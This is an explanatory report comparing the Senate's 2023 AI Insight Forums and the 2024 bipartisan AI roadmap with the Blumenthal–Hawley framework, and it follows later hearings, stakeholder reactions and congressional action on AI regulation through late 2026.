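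Hawley and Blumenthal, partners on the framework, disagreed about the forum. Hawley objected to the premise that senators should learn from these executives, while Blumenthal treated the forum as useful but insufficient. Hawley also said that Schumer, the majority leader, had not put a "single significant" piece of tech legislation on the floor in two years. Blumenthal had reason to be more tactful, because the framework needed floor time from Schumer, his own party's leader, to become law. That may have shaped his tone, but there is no direct evidence that it did, and Warren had spoken out despite belonging to Schumer's leadership team.

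### Whether the two efforts complemented each other

The two efforts drew on many of the same people. Sam Altman testified to the subcommittee in May and spoke at the first forum, and Russell and Yoshua Bengio took part in both efforts. Nvidia sent its chief scientist to Tuesday's hearing and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, to Wednesday's forum. This overlap shows that both sides valued similar expertise, but it could equally be a sign that they were duplicating each other's work rather than complementing it.

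Schumer wanted committees to lead on AI policy, and the Senate working group's 2024 roadmap describes the forums as "designed to complement previous and ongoing committee hearings". Cantwell told Axios that the forum was speeding up her committee's work because it gathered so much input from key players.

It is harder to show that the forums helped the Blumenthal–Hawley framework. According to Digital Watch's *Microsoft Vice Chair and President Brad Smith testimony before Senate on AI*, Smith's written testimony presented the framework as building on other federal efforts, including the forums. But the senators announced the framework five days before the first forum, so it cannot have drawn on anything the guests said there. The forums could only have helped later, by prompting changes to the text or persuading senators to vote for it. Changes to the text would have been difficult to justify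 because the forums were closed, and a subcommittee cannot cite an unrecorded discussion to defend a clause in a bill. Blumenthal planned to call the same people as witnesses, which would have solved that problem if they agreed to testify.

Blumenthal's timetable was hard to reconcile with Schumer's. Blumenthal wanted legislation by the end of 2023 and said Congress had to act with "dispatch". Schumer also promised action within months, but after the first forum he warned that moving too fast could "ruin things", and said the European Union had done so and now had to pull back. Schumer's last two forums took place on December 6, so if senators waited for all nine before settling on a bill, they would have less than four weeks to meet Blumenthal's target.

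Schumer's and Blumenthal's priorities were closer than their plans suggest, at least on elections. Schumer and Rounds wanted Congress to deal with election security early. Immediately after calling the two efforts compatible, Blumenthal said at the hearing that he was "very focused on election interference". He also praised a new bill by Hawley, Amy Klobuchar and two other senators to ban deceptive AI content about federal candidates. At the fifth forum, Schumer cited Klobuchar's election bills as an example of Congress moving quickly.

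Licensing divided them more, though Schumer did not reject it. Asked about the Blumenthal–Hawley proposal after the first forum, he said that some guests had mentioned licensing and testing but that "no consensus emerged yet". The heads of IBM and Google attended the forum, and Kang reported that both companies had already argued against a new oversight office. Seeking agreement among guests tends to favor measures that none of them strongly opposes, such as research funding, and a license would restrict the companies Schumer was consulting. Blumenthal could proceed without their consent if he had enough votes. Even Hawley was guarded about licensing that week, telling Communications Daily that it could be "sensible" if it gave the public a view into a company's operations.

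Miller reported that after the last forums, Rounds wanted the committees to take over and name the AI issues they cared about. Blumenthal and Hawley had already set out their priorities in the AI framework they published almost three months earlier.

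## The 2024 Senate roadmap compared with the framework

The AI Working Group published its roadmap on May 15, 2024, five months after the last forum and eight months after Blumenthal and Hawley announced their framework. The roadmap has 31 pages, and the last ten list the forum participants. Its recommendations come under eight headings, which follow the subjects of the second to ninth forums in order: innovation, the workforce, high-impact uses, elections, privacy and liability, transparency and copyright, safeguards against risk, and national security.

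### What the working group recommended

The roadmap begins with innovation, which takes up more than four pages, while elections, privacy and liability share a single page. The working group wanted Congress to raise federal spending on AI outside defense to "at least $32 billion per year" as soon as possible. That figure came from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a federal advisory body, and a guest at the first forum had asked for the same sum. The money would pay for research at agencies such as the National Science Foundation and the Department of Energy, and for chip design, prize competitions, and a shared supply of computing power and data for researchers. Some would go to the AI Safety Institute and to the agency that enforces export controls.

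In Senate Democrats' *Majority Leader Schumer Floor Remarks On The Release Of The Roadmap*, Schumer called the roadmap's funding proposal "a $32 billion surge in emergency funding". But the roadmap sets $32 billion as the yearly total to reach, and emergency money would cover only the gap between current spending and that total. The senators also listed defense projects without giving an amount. Schumer said Congress could spend a similar sum on those, according to Roll Call's *Senate AI ‘road map’ potentially a dangerous detour, critics say* (2024).

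The roadmap is advisory. The four senators could not appropriate money on their own or make a committee take up a subject, and they described their recommendations as areas of consensus that "merit bipartisan consideration". They supported all or part of six pending bills. One would establish the shared computing resource, and two would fund prize competitions. The other three would let small businesses spend federally backed loans on software, measure automation's effect on jobs, and look for gaps in financial regulation. None of the provisions they supported would impose a duty on an AI developer.

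### The two documents point by point

Neither the roadmap nor the framework was a bill. In *Blumenthal Delivers Opening Statement at Hearing on Legislating Artificial Intelligence*, Senator Blumenthal's office quoted him calling the framework "a blueprint for a path forward to achieve legislation". But in the framework text that his office published, Blumenthal and Hawley had already set out what companies "should be required" to do. In the roadmap, the working group mostly proposed subjects for legislation, which committees should "consider", "explore" or "investigate".

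| | Framework of 2023 | Roadmap of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing and a new regulator | Developers "should be required to register" with an independent body that licenses them | No license or new regulator; committees should "consider a resilient risk regime" |
| Testing before release | A condition of holding a license | The senators encourage companies to test; committees should work out what "would warrant a requirement" |
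| Liability and private suits | Congress "should ensure" that the regulator and harmed people can take companies to court; no Section 230 shield for AI | Committees should "consider whether there is a need" for more standards; nothing on private suits or Section 230 |
| Export controls | Congress "should utilize" them to keep advanced models and hardware from adversaries | Committees should develop a way to decide "when, or if" controls should cover powerful AI systems |
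| Transparency | Developers "should be required to disclose" essential facts about their models | Committees should "consider developing legislation" on disclosure that does "not inhibit innovation" |
| Children | "Strict limits should be imposed" on generative AI involving children | Committees should "consider legislation" under which companies take "reasonable steps" to account for risks to children |
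| Public money | No proposal | At least $32 billion a year outside defense |

Testing shows what the verbs mean in practice. Under the framework, a developer that did not test its model could not hold a license. The working group asked companies "not to release AI systems that cannot meet industry standards", which leaves industry to write the standards and each company to decide whether to follow them. But the group also asked committees to specify when the law should require an evaluation before release, and accepted that high-risk uses might need "case-by-case requirements".

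The roadmap is more specific than the framework about which systems a rule should cover. Forum guests had proposed sorting systems by computing power, size or use. The working group preferred to sort them by what they can do, and to use other measures as a stopgap where tests can't yet show that. This approach could cover Brad Smith's example of a small model with one dangerous skill, which a computing threshold would miss. *The Road to Regulating AI* (Frazier, 2024) quotes Melissa Hopkins of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, who favored this approach because it would leave most work on AI and biology unrestricted. However, someone has to test a model to learn whether the rules apply to it, and the roadmap doesn't propose a general duty to test.

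On a few subjects, the working group went further than Blumenthal and Hawley. It supported "a strong comprehensive federal data privacy law", while the framework has half a sentence on consumers' control of their data. It asked committees to consider banning social scoring, the rating of people by their behavior, as the law professor Woodrow Hartzog had urged at Blumenthal's hearing. It also wanted a way to decide whether an AI system would be so dangerous in an adversary's hands that the government should classify it, as it classifies nuclear weapons data.

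The two groups of senators agreed on many of the problems. Both wanted to mark AI-generated content, track AI's effect on jobs, and limit what adversaries can obtain. They came closest on AI-generated child sexual abuse material. The framework would directly prohibit its production, and the working group asked committees to "develop legislation" against it, without the usual "consider". On sexual deepfakes of adults, the framework called for a prohibition, while the working group supported "consideration of legislation".

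### Why the working group left bills to the committees

Schumer described the roadmap as a foundation for the committees' work, telling the Senate, "It's the committees that do the legislating." AI also falls under many committees, and he did not want a bill that was ready to wait for the others. *US Senate AI Working Group Releases Policy Roadmap* (Miller, Lennett and Hendrix, 2024) reported that Schumer had already ruled out waiting for "one huge comprehensive plan". As examples of progress, he named the Rules, Commerce, Homeland Security and Armed Services committees. He did not name Judiciary, the parent committee of Blumenthal's subcommittee, though he added that the list went on.

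These reasons explain why the working group did not write a comprehensive bill, but not why it took no position on licensing, since it was willing to support other senators' bills by name. A likelier reason is that the group limited itself to areas of consensus. Schumer had said after the first forum that there was no consensus on licensing, and the group's two Democrats and two Republicans could include only what all four would accept.

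Frazier reported that when critics complained about the lack of legislation, Schumer replied that the roadmap was meant to inform the committees. Schumer hoped they would produce bipartisan bills that Congress could pass before the end of 2024. According to Senate Democrats' *Majority Leader Schumer Statement After Convening Committee Chairs*, he then met the committee chairs and urged them to send AI bills to the full Senate.

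### How companies and advocates responded

Technology companies generally welcomed the roadmap. Arvind Krishna, IBM's chief executive and a guest at the first forum, said IBM would "help bring this roadmap to life", according to Miller and Hendrix (2024), in *US Senate AI Report Meets Mostly Disappointment, Condemnation*. Victoria Espinel, head of BSA, a trade group whose members include Microsoft and Oracle, praised the focus on innovation and the call for a privacy law. Todd O'Boyle of Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, was pleased that the senators had not proposed a "one-size-fits-all federal agency".

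Free-market writers were relieved for much the same reason. Reason's *Senate's AI Roadmap Released*, subtitled "It could have been a lot worse," noted that the roadmap, unlike the European Union's AI Act, imposed no new rules. The article was more critical of the $32 billion, given a forecast that private spending on AI could reach $200 billion by 2025. Matt Mittelsteadt of the Mercatus Center, a research center at George Mason University, liked the plans to train and recruit skilled workers. He objected to the possible export controls and classification of AI systems, which he thought addressed "overhyped" fears of an apocalypse.

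Miller and Hendrix found the response from civil society groups "almost uniformly negative", and vagueness was a frequent complaint. Janet Haven of Data & Society, who had asked for mandatory testing at the eighth forum, called the roadmap a "warmed-over white paper" of things to "consider" or "explore". Spencer Overton, a law professor at George Washington University, counted three uses of the word "bias", two of them in the appendix. In *Senate AI Roadmap Identifies Critical Threats. Now, Congress Must Act*, Public Citizen credited the senators with identifying the main issues but said they had endorsed few specific solutions. Chris Lewis of Public Knowledge was more positive. He valued the forums for educating senators and welcomed the support for a privacy law, but he still wanted a specialist regulator.

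Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West, who direct the AI Now Institute, said the forums had "functioned as a stalling tactic". The roadmap came eight months after the first forum, but the delay is not evidence of an intention to stall. Blumenthal and Hawley, who had not waited for the forums, had also not introduced a bill to enact their framework by then.

Organizations concerned with the most severe risks disagreed about the roadmap. The Center for AI Policy's *The Senate's AI Roadmap to Nowhere* (2024) criticized the roadmap for having "no destination" and the Senate for producing no draft legislation after a year of listening. The center had written its own model bill to create a federal office that would collect information on dangerous capabilities and prepare to intervene. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2024), an advocacy group, called the roadmap's coverage of both current harms and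 emerging threats "an impressive achievement". The group had lobbied for one of the recommendations, money for AI work at the federal standards agency, and also wanted Congress to follow the roadmap with legislation.

Two years later, the group made much firmer demands. In a letter of September 16, 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other organizations asked the Senate for "mandatory, binding, and enforceable safety standards". They cited that summer's incidents with AI agents and argued that companies' voluntary openness would keep falling short without federal rules.

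The roadmap's introduction refers to "potential doomsday scenarios", and the senators asked committees to assess how likely artificial general intelligence is and how dangerous it would be. Roll Call's criticism that the roadmap made no mention of extinction risks was therefore partly wrong, although the senators did not use the word "extinction". Rumman Chowdhury, an AI researcher who had attended the first forum, was more forgiving in the same article. She thought the group was unlikely to have advanced specific legislation in an election year, and called the roadmap "a guidance document".

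### Blumenthal and the hearing of September 2024

Blumenthal seems to have made no public comment on the roadmap, but he did discuss the pace of legislation on September 17, 2024, when his subcommittee heard from four people who had worked inside AI companies. According to Hendrix (2024), in *Transcript*, he feared that Congress would repeat its mistake with social media, which he described as "too little too late". He said several proposals were "ready to become law" and hoped the hearing would give his colleagues "the sense of urgency that I feel". As evidence that they could agree, he cited the Kids Online Safety Act, which the Senate had passed by 91 votes to 3. His opening statement did not mention Schumer or the roadmap, and he did not blame any senator for the delay.

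Blumenthal's own legislation was also late. A year after announcing the framework, he still had no bill text, though he hoped to have it "very, very shortly". He told supportive colleagues that he would not hold them to backing a bill they had not read. He and Hawley did not introduce their bill until a year after that.

The witnesses mostly supported binding rules. David Evan Harris, who had worked on responsible AI at Meta, said legislation needed "shalls rather than mays" because companies delay or avoid voluntary measures. He had seen lobbyists in California ask legislators to replace "shall" with "may" at the last minute. Harris and William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher, both endorsed the framework, and Saunders singled out its independent oversight body and mandatory transparency. When John Kennedy asked what good a license would do, Harris compared it to a license to practice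 law or medicine, which people can lose if they break their profession's code.

Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, proposed six lighter measures: transparency requirements, research on testing and safety, outside audits, whistleblower protection, more technical expertise in government, and clearer liability. She did not propose licensing and said her measures would not impede innovation. The roadmap covers most of the same subjects, but Toner wanted Congress to act on them immediately. Saunders and the computer scientist Margaret Mitchell also asked for whistleblower protection, which neither the roadmap nor the framework includes. Saunders said OpenAI had told him he would lose his shares in the company unless he signed an agreement not to criticize it.

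The hearing also showed the limits of Schumer's reliance on committees. When the roadmap came out, he had pointed to three bipartisan election bills in the Rules Committee as proof of progress. The committee sent all three to the full Senate, but in September Amy Klobuchar said Mitch McConnell, the Republican leader, was "having an issue" with two of them, a ban on deceptive deepfakes of candidates and a labeling requirement for political ads made with AI. She feared the two bills would not pass before the election, and they did not.

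### What Congress had enacted or funded by late 2026

Congress has enacted few of the roadmap's proposals for regulation. The clearest exception is the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025. The law makes it a crime to publish intimate images, including AI-generated ones, without the consent of the people shown, and requires online platforms to remove them on request. It also partly meets the framework's demand for a ban on sexual deepfakes.

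It is less clear how much of the research program Congress had funded, because the $32 billion target covers many agencies' budgets and the senators set no deadline for reaching it.

There was still no general federal law on AI. In March 2026, Axios' *White House AI rollout exposes widening rift* described Republicans as divided over children's safety, copyright and data centers, all subjects the working group had passed to committees two years earlier. Roll Call reported that John Thune and Klobuchar built their 2026 draft on a bill they had moved through committee in the previous Congress. In their September letter asking for a vote on their own bill, Blumenthal and Hawley warned that Congress "cannot delay legislating to address frontier AI risks much longer", according to Solender.

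The Democrats' victory in the November 2026 elections made the Senate's slow pace on AI an issue in their leadership contest. In a November 19 letter, Senator John Hickenlooper told Schumer and his challenger, Chris Van Hollen of Maryland, that the Senate was "acting too slowly" on AI (Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2026). He wanted the next majority leader to have a plan for regulation ready on the first day, and suggested a select committee on AI. The Associated Press's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (2026) reported that Senate Democrats were debating how to establish guardrails quickly.

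Van Hollen answered with a plan for "enforceable guardrails", Giella (2026) reported in *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader*. The plan included mandatory independent evaluations of leading AI companies and liability for developers, both closer to the framework than to the roadmap. Merve Hickok and Marc Rotenberg of the Center for AI and Digital Policy had objected to the closed forums in 2023. In *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, Hickok and Rotenberg (2026) called Schumer's decision to do so much of the work in private "a consequential mistake" and urged the next leader not to repeat it.
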